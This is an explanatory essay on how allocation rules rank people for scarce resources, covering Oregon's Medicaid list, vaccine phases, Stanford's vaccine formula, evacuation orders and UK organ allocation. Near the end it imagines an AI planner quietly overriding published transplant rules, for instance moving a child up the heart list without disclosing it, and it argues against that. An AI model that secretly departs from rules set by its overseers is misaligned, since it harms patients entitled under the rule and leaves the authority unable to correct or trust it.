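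The survey could not measure such a duty because respondents rated how bad they would find each symptom if they had it themselves. They were not asked which patient they would treat first, but the commission then used their ratings as if those settled priorities between patients.

Eddy accepted that people care about rescue but thought the method could account for it. He argued that people benefit from knowing that others will be saved, which he called "vicarious utility", and that a better survey could measure this benefit. Baker doubts this would be easy, since Eddy's questions seem even harder to answer than the original ones.

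According to *Cost Containment in Oregon*, a letter replying to Eddy, he also blamed bad data, including cost errors and loosely defined health states. Later evidence supports him. In *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness*, Tengs, Meyer and colleagues (1996) compared Oregon's lists with published cost-effectiveness estimates, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was −0.08 for the 1990 list, which used a formula meant to rank treatments by cost-effectiveness, and 0.39 for the 1991 list, which replaced the formula with a process that relied far more on the commissioners' judgment.

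*Severity as a moral qualifier of malady* sets out an objection from other critics, that the rule of rescue is a psychological trait rather than a moral rule and leads people to favour identifiable patients over equally needy unidentified ones. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* describes a British case from 2005, in which local health officials refused to fund the breast cancer drug Herceptin for one patient, then reversed their decision after the health secretary questioned it.

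This objection applies well to Coby Howard, whose name the public knew. It is weaker against the people who rejected the 1990 list, because that list ranked conditions and nobody knew who the future patients would be. Someone could object to ranking ectopic pregnancy beside a damaged tooth simply because a patient with an ectopic pregnancy stands to lose much more.

### How the commissioners reordered the list

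The commission dropped the cost formula and sorted treatments into 17 broad categories, which the commissioners ranked after public hearings and 47 community meetings. About two-thirds of the people at those meetings were health care workers. The top category was acute fatal conditions for which treatment brings full recovery, followed by maternity care. Treatments with little or no effect on quality of life came last. Within each category, the commission ordered treatments by net benefit, still using the survey weights. The commissioners then reviewed the list line by line and moved items by hand. The 1991 list had 709 lines, and the legislature agreed to fund the first 587.

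Staff thought this last review had moved about a quarter of the lines. In the evaluation that Terdal reproduces, the Office of Technology Assessment found that 53% had moved at least 25 places and 24% at least 100. Treatment for Lyme disease rose from line 607 to line 387 and gained funding. Medical therapy for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, fell from line 235 to line 609 and lost funding. In all, 30 treatments moved into the funded part of the list and 30 moved out. The office concluded that net benefit had "surprisingly little effect" on the final order. The commissioners' judgment had shaped the list more than the survey data and clinical estimates that appeared to produce it, and nobody could have reproduced the list from the published method.

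### The federal objection

Oregon needed federal approval for the plan. In August 1992 Louis Sullivan, the US health secretary, refused it, saying that the list valued a disabled person's life less than that of a person without a disability and so conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act, which had just come into effect. His department objected mainly to the telephone survey, citing research showing that people without a disability systematically undervalue life with one. Oregon's own report had noted that people with experience of a problem rated it as less severe than others did.

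Oregon's lawyers replied that the survey had only a limited effect on the ranking. The department pointed to Oregon's own test, in which replacing the survey values with a constant 0.5 moved more than 120 services by at least 30 places, and one by 161. It also objected that the commissioners had adjusted the ranking by hand to favour treatments that restore the "ability to function", and that the plan would pay for liver transplants for cirrhosis unless alcohol had caused it.

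The survey's weights could disadvantage disabled patients. Suppose a treatment saves a patient from certain death but leaves her using a wheelchair. Oregon's respondents took 0.373 off perfect health for using a walker or wheelchair, so the formula credits the treatment with 0.627, compared with 1 for a full recovery. In an earlier Californian survey, which Oregon had adapted, the deduction for a similar limitation was only 0.060, so the same treatment would score 0.94.

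The Office of Technology Assessment suggests that the design of the questions caused much of this difference. Oregonians rated the wheelchair on its own against perfect health, but they rated some other problems only as additions to an already terrible state. Losing consciousness from seizures, blackouts or coma took off just 0.114 because respondents had imagined it happening to someone who was already bedridden in hospital and needed help to eat. Being overweight or having acne took off more, 0.215. Some answers from 38% of respondents were also logically inconsistent, such as rating a health problem above the best possible health. An AI planner trained on these ratings would have learned the effects of the questionnaire as well as the public's values.

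The commission removed the survey data, and the federal government approved the plan in 1993. DiPrete and Coffman say that the commissioners' subjective judgment then mattered more, because the government had ruled out most objective measures of health outcomes. Robert Kaplan, who developed the original quality-of-life scale, was angry about the change because a list without quality weights undervalues treatments that improve a disabled person's life without saving it or curing the disability. Quality weights can therefore help disabled patients when a treatment relieves a disability, although they can harm these patients when the treatment is life-saving.

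In 2006, Oregon returned to a formula. Each treatment earns points for factors such as its effect on healthy life, suffering and other people. The commission multiplies those points by the treatment's effectiveness, the need for medical services and a weight for the category. Maternity care has a weight of 100, and conditions that clear up on their own have a weight of 5. All else equal, a remedy for a minor rash would need 20 times as many points as maternity care to rank as high. The commission uses cost only to break ties. The State of Oregon's *Prioritization Methodology* reports that commissioners had to adjust fewer than 5% of lines by hand, compared with over 70% under the old method.

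The commissioners were therefore objecting to the 1990 formula rather than to formulas in general. It had no term for how important it was to treat a condition, and the public survey had not supplied one. Oregon's experience suggests that people can reject a ranking built from their own answers, so anyone who elicits preferences should also show people the resulting ranking before adopting it.

### Vaccine phases and age bands

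When the first Covid-19 vaccines arrived in December 2020, US officials had to rank groups of people. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the federal government on vaccines, recommended this order:

| Phase | Who was eligible |
|---|---|
| 1a | Health care workers and residents of long-term care homes |
| 1b | People aged 75 and over, and frontline essential workers such as police officers, teachers and grocery workers |
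| 1c | People aged 65 to 74, people aged 16 to 64 with high-risk medical conditions, and other essential workers |
| 2 | Everyone else aged 16 and over |

The phases combine several of the principles that Persad and colleagues list. Age and medical conditions predict who is likely to die. Health care and other essential workers are more exposed to the virus, and they provide services that other people need.

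States did not have to follow the recommendations, and many changed them. In Conley and Davis's account, West Virginia planned to vaccinate the elderly first, because most deaths were among them, and deal with everyone else later. New York and North Carolina adopted complex schemes, which in practice favoured people with medical connections, political influence or good internet access. They conclude that local politics shaped the rollout much more than bioethics did.

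They think the West Virginia approach worked well early on. But by early 2022, only 56% of the state's population was fully vaccinated, compared with at least 75% in New York. This is weak evidence against the age rule, since by then the vaccine was plentiful and the totals depended largely on who wanted it. The states also differed in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the early priority order.

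An age band is easy to explain, and staff can check a date of birth in seconds. Finer targeting can reach people at greater risk, but someone has to verify their jobs and diagnoses. Suppose a detailed rule selects people who would benefit 20% more on average, but the extra checks reduce daily vaccinations by 20%. The daily benefit is then 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 times that of the age rule, so the detailed rule does slightly worse. If the checks reduce vaccinations by only 10%, the ratio is 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, and the detailed rule does better.

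Ranking people by age alone also puts a retired person who can stay at home ahead of a younger bus driver who cannot, and it ignores who is likely to infect others. An AI planner could make finer targeting easier if it had reliable records of people's work and health. If the records were incomplete, its rankings could reflect which data were missing instead of who was at risk.

### Stanford's vaccine formula

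Stanford Health Care's *COVID-19 Vaccine Media Kit* (2020) promised urgent access for frontline workers and a plan to vaccinate about 35,000 staff within two to three months. Stanford Medicine, the university's hospital system in California, used an algorithm to choose the first 5,000. Only seven of those chosen were residents or fellows, who are qualified doctors still in specialist training. Stanford had about 1,300 residents and fellows, many of whom were treating Covid-19 patients.

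People wrote the algorithm's formula by hand rather than training it on past decisions or survey answers. It gave employees points for age, job and workplace factors, and priority under state public health guidelines. The AI Incident Database's *Frontline workers protest at Stanford after hospital distributed vaccine to administrators* classes it as a rules-based formula and repeats an allegation that it favoured seniority.

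Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) reports two reasons for the low number, which a chief resident passed on to colleagues: residents were young, and they had no assigned "location" to enter into the calculation.

A blank field can lower a person's priority. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the formula divides age by 100 and adds up to 1 point for the risk at a person's assigned workplace. A 60-year-old manager in a low-risk office gets 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70. A 30-year-old resident on a Covid-19 ward should get 0.30 + 0.80 = 1.10. If her location is blank, the formula counts her workplace risk as zero, so she gets 0.30 and ranks below the manager.

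Even a lottery would have served the residents better. If they were among the 35,000 staff, a random draw for 5,000 doses would have reached about 185 of them on average. Stanford could have found the problem before releasing the list by counting how many people from each job were on it. Checking the arithmetic would not have been enough, because the formula could run exactly as written and still fail to protect frontline staff.

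On 17 December the residents' representatives wrote to the hospital's leaders, and the next day residents and fellows protested outside a planned celebration of the first vaccinations. A Stanford director told the protesters that the algorithm "clearly didn't work", according to BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020). That was true, but people at Stanford had chosen the algorithm's inputs and weights and approved the result. Stanford's leaders apologised the same day and promised a more transparent process, although Government Technology reports that the hospital declined to discuss the algorithm. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020) reported that within a week they had replaced the algorithm with a method that gave more weight to Covid-19 exposure in clinical settings.

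## Evacuation orders: hospitals, wildfires and Kabul

In an evacuation, people compete for limited ways out, such as a lift, a lane of road or a seat on a plane. They have to leave before the danger arrives, and usually nobody knows exactly when that will be. Some people also take much longer to move than others. Moving one patient on a ventilator can take as long as moving a busload of people who can walk, so moving the most fragile first may delay many others.

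### Hospitals: the sickest or the most mobile

The *Hospital Evacuation Decision Guide*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes two opposite orders for moving patients. Hospitals have usually started with the patients who need the most care, often because those patients depend on power and water that are failing. When a building may collapse at any moment, staff may instead start with the most mobile patients, because that gets the most people out.

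Hospitals used both orders after the Northridge earthquake in California in 1994. Six evacuated immediately, and five of them took their sickest patients first. Staff at the sixth feared the building was about to collapse, so they began with patients who could walk, starting on the ground floor and working upwards. They then moved patients who could not walk but needed little other help, followed by those in intensive care and finally those who were trapped.

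Someone who wants to save as many lives as possible could choose either order, depending on how long the building is likely to stand, so the two orders need not reflect different values. Much of the choice depends on that prediction, and a planner that gets it wrong will apply the wrong rule.

Available transport can also change the official order. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Charity Hospital in New Orleans planned to move intensive-care patients first, but the streets had flooded and these patients could not travel by boat, so they waited for large trucks. The city's children's hospital gave more weight to matching each patient with trained staff and suitable transport than to moving the sickest first. AHRQ adds that moving mobile patients first makes less sense when few patients are mobile, as at another New Orleans hospital where half the patients depended on ventilators.

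Some places have no common rule to follow. *Current Perspectives and Concerns Facing Hospital Evacuation* surveyed representatives of countries inside and outside the European Union and found no standard guideline among them.

Doctors at Memorial Medical Center, also in New Orleans, improvised, and the journalist Sheri Fink reconstructed their decisions in *The Deadly Choices at Memorial* (2009). As the water rose, the doctors agreed to send out babies in intensive care, pregnant women and critically ill adults first. One senior doctor proposed that patients with do-not-resuscitate orders go last, reasoning that they had the least to lose. After the power failed, staff sorted the remaining patients into three groups. Those who could sit up or walk went first, those who needed more help went second, and those who were very ill or had do-not-resuscitate orders went last.

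Workers later removed 45 bodies from the hospital. The evacuation order cannot explain all of those deaths, because patients had also endured days of extreme heat without power. Investigators suspected that staff had hastened some deaths with drugs, but a grand jury declined to indict the accused doctor in 2007.

The use of do-not-resuscitate orders is the most troubling part of the improvised rule. Under such an order, staff do not try to restart a patient's heart if it stops. The order does not mean the patient is about to die or would give up a place on a helicopter. A planner that found the order in a patient's record could make the same mistake, especially if it had learned from past decisions like these.

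### How an evacuation optimiser works

An evacuation optimiser divides time into steps and gives every exit, road or vehicle a capacity for each step. If a road carries 600 cars an hour, it can take 100 in a ten-minute step. The software then schedules who moves in which step, within those capacities, to minimise a quantity called the objective, such as the time at which the last person gets out or the sum of everyone's waiting times.

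Suppose a hospital has 40 patients who can walk and six on ventilators, and only one loading bay. Every ten minutes, staff can load either a bus with 20 walking patients or an ambulance with one ventilated patient. The evacuation needs two buses and six ambulances, so it takes 80 minutes in any order.

If the optimiser minimises total waiting time, it sends the buses first. The walking patients leave after 10 and 20 minutes, and the ventilated patients leave one at a time between 30 and 80 minutes:

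(20 × 10) + (20 × 20) + (30 + 40 + 50 + 60 + 70 + 80) = 930 patient-minutes

The software put ventilated patients last, without being instructed to, because a bus removes 20 people from the queue in the time an ambulance removes one. The hospital can change this order by adding a priority constraint, such as a deadline for evacuating every ventilated patient.

| Deadline for ventilated patients | Best order | Total wait (patient-minutes) | Average wait |
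|---|---|---|---|
| None | Two buses, then six ambulances | 930 | 20 minutes |
| 70 minutes | One bus, six ambulances, one bus | 2,070 | 45 minutes |
| 60 minutes | Six ambulances, then two buses | 3,210 | 70 minutes |

Putting all the ventilated patients first adds 2,280 patient-minutes of waiting, although the last person still leaves after 80 minutes. Whether the extra waiting is justified depends on the danger. If the ventilators' batteries last an hour, sending the buses first leaves two patients without power before they get out, while sending the ambulances first leaves none. But if the building will collapse after 20 minutes, sending the buses first saves 40 people instead of two.

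The hospital could instead give each minute of a ventilated patient's wait more weight in the objective. In this example, the ambulances go first only if that weight is more than 20 times a walking patient's.

With the 70-minute deadline, the best plan follows neither of the two standard orders. Childers, Mayorga and Taaffe similarly found that clearing one group of patients completely before starting on the other is not always optimal. They used a dynamic programming model, which works out the best decision at each stage of an evacuation. But mixed plans may be harder for staff to remember, and the simpler rule has an advantage when the phones are down.

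### Wildfire zones and west Altadena

Wildfire evacuations give priority to places instead of individuals. Planners divide an area into zones before any fire starts, often along major streets. During a fire, commanders choose which zones receive an advisory warning and which receive a mandatory order. Issuing these in stages lets people in the most threatened zones use the roads first.

A trigger is a condition for commanders to act, such as the fire reaching a certain ridge, and it has to leave people enough time to get away. Suppose officials need an hour to approve and send an order, households need another hour to leave, and the fire advances at one mile an hour. Officials must then start the approval process when the fire is two miles away. A care home that needs three hours to move its residents would need a trigger at four miles. A single trigger for the whole zone would either be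 too late for the care home or send everyone else away earlier than necessary.

On 7 January 2025 the Eaton Fire broke out in the mountains above Altadena, a community near Los Angeles. Lake Avenue, a north–south street, formed a boundary between evacuation zones. The main times come from Los Angeles County's published summary of its official after-action review and from a later investigation, Citygate Associates' *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026).

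| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:15 p.m. | The fire starts |
| 6:45 p.m. | High winds ground all aircraft |
| 7:26 p.m. | The county sends its first evacuation orders, none of them for west Altadena |
| 9:00 p.m. | Orders cover zones immediately east of Lake Avenue |
| 12:55 a.m. | A house is on fire west of Lake Avenue, the first case that damage records confirm |
| 2:18 a.m. | Commanders hear on the radio that the fire is moving west |
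| 3:25 a.m. | The county sends its first orders for west Altadena |
| After 5:00 a.m. | The main fire front crosses Lake Avenue |

West Altadena got its orders eight hours after the first zones did. After the 2:18 radio report, choosing the zones, passing them to the emergency office and sending the alerts took 67 minutes. The orders went out before the main front arrived, but windblown embers had already started fires in the area.

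The Eaton Fire killed 19 people, and Pasadena Now reports that 18 of them lived west of Lake Avenue. A state audit published in December 2026 found that all 19 died in groups of zones that received alerts only when the fire was within half a mile or had already arrived, according to MyNewsLA's *Audit Finds Delayed Alerts in Palisades, Eaton Fires* (2026). The auditors did not establish that late alerts caused any of the deaths. They found that most of the 31 people killed in the Eaton Fire and the Palisades Fire, which broke out the same day, were over 50 or had potential disabilities, and they recommended more targeted evacuation help for people who need it.

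Reviewers disagree about whether commanders should have acted sooner. *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025), by the county's consultants, McChrystal Group, found a series of weaknesses rather than a single point of failure. These included contradictory policies on who had the authority to order an evacuation. Some field staff recalled that before midnight they had urged commanders to evacuate the Altadena foothills. The amended review, *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026), says that text messages from that time named only two zones, both in Sierra Madre to the east, and do not confirm the recollection.

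In a review requested by the county fire department, Citygate Associates found "no failure" by commanders to request the orders sooner. Fire was destroying homes to the east, smoke hid the slopes, and a 1993 fire in the same mountains had also pushed east at first. But the firm's own timeline includes a battalion chief's report of a building on fire west of Lake Avenue at 11:49 p.m. According to the Los Angeles Times, a state-commissioned timeline showed spread to the west as early as 9:30 p.m., almost six hours before the area received any alert.

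The commanders may have followed a normal practice that was inadequate. The county had no policy of warning every zone next to one under an evacuation order, although commanders sometimes did so. Under such a policy, the 9:00 p.m. orders would have triggered warnings for the zones just across Lake Avenue more than six hours before residents there heard anything. An AI planner that applied the county's policies exactly would not have sent those warnings either. But wider warnings displace people who may turn out to be safe, and commanders and local cities argued over this during the evening.

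Better software would have needed better information. Citygate Associates notes that the available fire-spread models can predict how fire moves through vegetation but not among buildings, and that they need regular observations to correct them. Satellite images showed the fire moving a long way west through the mountains between 9:08 and 9:52 p.m., but commanders did not have those images that night.

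Zone orders also depend on people being able to leave once they receive them. Los Angeles County acknowledges that some older residents were not monitoring alerts or had trouble moving. By about 8 p.m., emergency crews were evacuating about 250 patients from a Pasadena convalescent hospital. Crews reached a retirement community west of Lake Avenue at about 4 a.m., and carrying residents down the stairs took hours. As in the loading-bay example, the plan needs to account explicitly for people who are slow to move.

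Language models can help with another part of the problem, predicting who will leave. *From Perceptions to Decisions* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined a language model with theories of how people judge risk, and tested the combined model on three sets of survey answers from wildfire survivors. The combined model predicted the survivors' decisions better than traditional behavioural models. That could help a planner estimate traffic, but the experiment did not involve ranking anyone, so it does not show whether a language model would follow an official order of priority for evacuation.

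### The Kabul airlift

When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, the United States and the United Kingdom had about two weeks to fly people out. Both governments decided who was eligible based on legal status or connection to the country, and broadly gave their own nationals priority.

| Group | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Nationals and residents | Citizens, permanent residents and their close families | British nationals and their dependants |
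| People who had worked for the government | Local embassy staff and Afghans eligible for Special Immigrant Visas | Staff eligible under the Afghan Relocations and Assistance Policy |
| Others in danger | Other Afghans at particular risk | "Special cases", such as judges, journalists and human rights defenders |

The last group was the hardest to define and potentially the largest. The US State Department's *After Action Review on Afghanistan*, released in 2023, found that when the operation began, senior officials had not clearly decided which at-risk Afghans to include. Washington then kept changing its guidance on who was eligible. Officials in Kabul also received many requests to rescue particular people, and acting on these requests often put staff in greater danger and slowed the movement of larger groups.

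Raphael Marshall, a British Foreign Office official who had worked on the special cases, gave written evidence to Parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee in 2021. Marshall estimated that between 75,000 and 150,000 people, including dependants, had applied, and that fewer than 5% had received any help. The inbox usually held more than 5,000 unread emails, and one afternoon Marshall was the only person working through it.

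An unread application has no chance under any priority rule, however fair. A language model could have read and sorted those emails within hours, but ministers would still have had to decide how to rank, say, a judge in hiding against a journalist whose family the Taliban had threatened. The committee's report, *Missing in Action* (2022), criticised the government for having no plan to evacuate Afghans who had supported the British mission without working for it directly.

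The committee also examined an exception for staff of Nowzad, an animal charity. The government authorised their evacuation late in the airlift, although they did not meet the Foreign Office's criteria for priority. Several senior officials believed the prime minister, Boris Johnson, had been involved. Johnson denied it, but the committee said nobody had offered a plausible alternative explanation. The staff did not get through to the airport in time and left Afghanistan later by land. If the criteria had been a default with recorded exceptions, someone would have had to write down who approved this exception and why.

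## The UK liver and heart allocation rules

Organ allocation involves much less improvisation than an airlift. The UK's transplant service publishes the order in which it offers organs and expects hospitals to follow it. In its heart policy, NHS Blood and Transplant (2022) tells every centre to use the same criteria, in the interests of "equity and justice", and deals directly with any that do not. An AI planner working in this system would have to treat the rules as binding. But doctors and patients have challenged the liver and heart rules for ranking young people too low, and in December 2026 the service announced a change to the heart rule.

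### How the liver score works

Until 2018, the service offered each liver to a transplant centre by geographic zone, and the centre chose among its own patients by how badly they needed a transplant. The National Liver Offering Scheme replaced this with a single national list. Most patients' place on the list depends on their Transplant Benefit Score (TBS). In the service's own evaluation, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues say they know of no earlier scheme that offered organs by a statistical prediction of benefit.

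The developers fitted two models to the records of earlier patients. One predicts how long a patient will survive without a transplant, and the other predicts how long the same patient will survive with the liver on offer. The score is the difference:

score = predicted survival with this liver − predicted survival without a transplant

Both predictions cover only the next five years. Software ranks the patients by score and offers the liver to the one with the highest. If that patient declines, the next one gets the offer. The models use 28 characteristics of the patient and the donor, so the order can change from one liver to another.

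The TBS is a codified rule that uses learned predictions. Its main value judgment is that a liver should go to the patient who will gain the most survival time from it over the next five years. Unlike the US organ scores, it does not add up points for separate values.

### What the five-year limit does

Suppose a 60-year-old and a 30-year-old have equally severe liver disease, judging by their blood tests. In this invented example, the older patient would live 1 year without a transplant and the younger one 2.5 years, because younger patients tend to survive longer with the disease. With a transplant, they would live 15 and 35 years. The younger patient would gain more years overall, but the older patient would gain more if the score counted only the first few years.

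| Years counted | Gain for the 60-year-old | Gain for the 30-year-old | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 | The 60-year-old |
| 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 | The 60-year-old |
| 20 | 15 − 1 = 14 | 20 − 2.5 = 17.5 | The 30-year-old |
| No limit | 15 − 1 = 14 | 35 − 2.5 = 32.5 | The 30-year-old |

The five-year limit ignores 10 of the older patient's years after the transplant and 30 of the younger patient's. Doubling the limit to ten years would not help the 30-year-old, because the order changes only when the limit exceeds 16.5 years. The real models use probabilities, so raising the limit would shift the ranking gradually, but a modest increase might do little for young patients.

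The developers chose five years because they lacked data for a longer period. In *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues treat this as a common flaw in predictive systems, where the model predicts a different quantity from the one people care about. They add that public information about the score focused on its inputs, although the choice of what to predict often matters more for fairness.

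The limit also makes the second model almost irrelevant. About 85% of patients survive five years after a liver transplant, so predicted survival with a transplant is roughly 4.5 years for most groups. If that number is nearly the same for everyone, subtracting survival without a transplant ranks patients by how soon they would die without one. Persad and colleagues reject this sickest-first principle, and the service adopted the TBS partly to go beyond it.

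### The evidence on age

In 2024, researchers modelled the score using blood results and ages from patients assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023, combined with representative synthetic data. Of 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. The researchers compared patients aged 25 to 49 with those aged 60 and over. UKELD in the table is the severity score the UK used before the TBS.

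| Median | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older patients were no sicker by UKELD, or by the severity scores used in the United States and in Eurotransplant, a group of European countries that share organs. Yet their median TBS was almost twice as high. Nearly all of the difference comes from the first model, since the two groups' predicted survival differs by 598 days without a transplant and only 26 days with one. Some older patients could reach a score likely to bring an offer with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60 to reach such a score.

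Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times in 2023 that patients under 45 could never score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The Edinburgh figures support a slightly weaker claim, that many of these patients had to be extremely ill to get priority. The figures also show how the formula treats typical patients, but not how many young people died because of it.

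The service's evaluation is much more favourable to the score. Before the launch, Allen and colleagues simulated who would have received livers under each model alone and under the two combined, using patients whose records had not gone into the models. The combined score performed best when judged by deaths on the waiting list and years of life. In the scheme's first two years, the service used the TBS to offer 68% of livers from donors who had died after brain death. Compared with the period before, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, patients survived longer after joining the list, and survival after transplants did not get worse.

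This is good evidence that the new scheme as a whole saved lives, but weaker evidence for the score, because the service moved from zones to a national list at the same time. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the gains came from sharing livers nationally, from a better estimate of need, or from both. Two years of results also cannot settle the argument about age, because a count of deaths on the waiting list gives equal weight to the deaths of a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old, and the complaint is that these losses are not equal.

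The two sides are partly applying different standards of fairness. After the score was introduced, livers moved from younger patients to older ones, and death rates on the waiting list became equal across ages. Someone who thinks each patient should have the same chance of surviving the wait could call that a success, but not someone who wants the most years of life from each liver, which is how the service described its aim. The facts are also disputed. The Edinburgh researchers warn that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data may have made the predictions inaccurate. If the first model overestimates how long young patients can wait, the score fails by both standards.

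Narayanan and colleagues list some possible repairs. The service could collect longer-term data, or require recipients' ages to stay roughly in line with a target that society accepts. Removing age from the models would be a simpler way to satisfy the public, but they dislike this option because deleting a sensitive input usually does little to make a model fair. Someone with authority would have to set any target for ages. Trivedi's patients favoured the young partly because younger people were more often born with liver disease or developed it as children, while older people's illness more often came from drinking or other habits. The AMA tells physicians to ignore such appeals to responsibility.

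### Cancer and the letters in The Lancet

The first version of the TBS also predicted that a patient with cancer would live longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer, an error that nobody defends as a value judgment. Longer predicted survival without a transplant lowers the score, so the formula rarely gave livers to patients with cancer in its first three years, excluding the period when its use was suspended because of Covid-19. The service revised the score in 2022 to correct this, but kept the five-year limit.

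The developers had used separate models, built from separate data, for patients with and without cancer. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in those data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each model could then look reasonable by itself, and the absurd result appeared only when someone ran the same patient through both.

Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) made the criticism in The Lancet, in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, and called for more transparency. A reader's comment below Narayanan and colleagues' article summarises two letters in response. Raj and colleagues argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. They also pointed to the fall in waiting-list deaths. Qu and Schmelzle objected that MELD, the severity score the critics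 preferred, has its own problems with cancer patients. Stutchfield, Attia and Rowe (2023) replied for the critics that July in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*.

Raj and colleagues may well be right that cancer patients as a group can wait longer. That would explain the group's lower average score, but not why adding cancer to one patient's record, with everything else unchanged, lengthens that patient's predicted life.

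### Children and adult hearts

The heart rule does not use predictions. The service sorts patients by urgency (super-urgent, urgent or non-urgent) and by category (adult, small adult or child), and offers each heart to one group after another. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Fixed-term working group to review the allocation policy of donor hearts* (2025) sets out the old order for hearts from donors aged 16 or over. Hearts donated after brain death went first to super-urgent and urgent adults, then to super-urgent and urgent children and small adults, then to non-urgent patients. A super-urgent child therefore ranked behind an urgent adult. For hearts donated after circulatory death, super-urgent adults came before super-urgent children.

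Clinicians at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, asked for a review. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Wait list outcomes and post-transplant survival for paediatric heart patients* gave the working group these figures for people who joined the urgent list between April 2018 and March 2023. Deaths include patients taken off the list because their condition had worsened.

| Urgent patients | Number | Transplanted within a year | Died within a year |
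|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 637 | 66% | 12% |
| All children | 165 | 50% | 19% |
| Children aged 11 or under | 133 | 46% | 23% |
| Children over 11 | 32 | 69% | 3% |

Survival in the year after a transplant was above 80% in every group and did not differ significantly by age or urgency among the children, so there was no sign that hearts given to urgent children would be wasted. But the case against the old order is less simple than the headline comparison of 19% with 12% makes it look. Children over 11, who are the most likely to be big enough for an adult heart, did at least as well as adults. Only one of the 32 died, though the group is too small to prove much. Most deaths were among small children, many of whom could not use an adult's heart under any rule. The working group expected small children to benefit indirectly, because when an older child takes an adult heart, a child's heart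 becomes available for someone smaller.

NHS Blood and Transplant had known about the longer waits since at least 2019, when its *Nearly a quarter of children waiting for an organ transplant* reported that children waited more than two and a half times as long as adults for an urgent heart. The service attributed this to the shortage of donors of the right size and encouraged families to talk about donation. In December 2023 it removed a limit on the height difference between donor and recipient. Its *Paediatric access to adult donor hearts* reported that this let Great Ormond Street accept adult hearts from anywhere in the country. The change applied to the non-urgent sequence, so urgent adults still came before urgent children.

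The working group, which included two transplant recipients and the mother of a third, considered several new priority orders in 2025. A proposal from Newcastle would have merged the adult and child lists at the top levels of urgency and ranked everyone by waiting time. Hearts would then have travelled further, taken more flights and spent more time without a blood supply, and possibly more would have failed in adult recipients. Another option was to apply the existing order for children's hearts to all hearts. This would have been easy to introduce, but it would have put urgent children above super-urgent adults, which the group thought unfair.

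Members also thought the public might prefer to put children first where the law allowed it, but they cited no survey. Elicited preferences could have helped here, since the group was choosing a rule and had to guess at the public's view. The group concluded that using age in a rule would probably be lawful if there was a clinical reason.

On 2 December 2026 the service announced that from the following week it would offer suitable adult hearts to urgent children before adults. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) attributes the decision to pressure from children's heart specialists and families, and to debates in Parliament in late November on a health bill. By then, urgent children were waiting up to five times as long as urgent adults. The service expects the change to increase heart transplants in children by a third. The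 article leaves unclear whether urgent children will also come before super-urgent adults, the order the working group had rejected.

The extra transplants for children will mean fewer for adults unless more hearts become usable. A fair test of the new rule would count deaths on both the children's and adults' waiting lists.

### An AI planner under the old rules

A planner that applied the first version of the TBS perfectly would have passed over patients with cancer. A model trained on past allocations could easily have learned the same pattern, because the records for those years contain few cancer patients who received livers through the score. It could also have kept that pattern after the service corrected the formula in 2022.

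The planner could have caught this fault by altering one field in a patient's record at a time and flagging results that no doctor would believe, such as cancer lengthening a patient's life. It would not have needed authority to change the order.

Age is harder because the formula conflicts with its stated purpose. A planner told to follow the formula gives the liver to the 60-year-old, while one told to maximise years of life gives it to the 30-year-old. To follow the purpose, the planner would need survival estimates beyond five years, which the developers did not have. It would also be deciding for the health service that the younger patient's later decades outweigh the older patient's more immediate danger. It would be better for the planner to apply the official score and report each case in which counting survival beyond five years would reverse the order. The Liver Advisory Group,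 which has the power to change the rule, could then see how often this happens.

Better prediction would not have changed heart allocation, because the order of the groups was fixed. A planner that moved a child up without disclosing it would have given the child a heart that should have been offered first to an adult under the published rule. The planner would have been most useful for simulating the proposals, because the working group wanted the effects of each one modelled before any change. More than sixteen months passed between the group's report and the announcement.

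### How outsiders found the faults

The Financial Times reported the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who learned by accident that the TBS would decide whether she got a liver. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and when she asked the health service for an explanation, it repeatedly told her she would not understand. Narayanan and colleagues report that she found doctors could not override the score and there was no process for appealing it, although the UK does have an appeals panel for liver patients.

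Meredith then found a web calculator for the score, built by the team of Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and one of the critics in The Lancet. Anyone can enter a patient's details, change only the age and see how the score changes. Meredith did not need to understand the statistics to see how the formula affected people like her. A hospital that used a private model trained on past decisions could offer a similar calculator, but outsiders could not build one themselves unless the hospital released the model.

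The fault in the heart rule was even easier to see because the order was set out in a public policy. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Cardiothoracic Advisory Group* page also has the group's papers, including waiting-list figures for children, so campaigners could compare the rule with its results.

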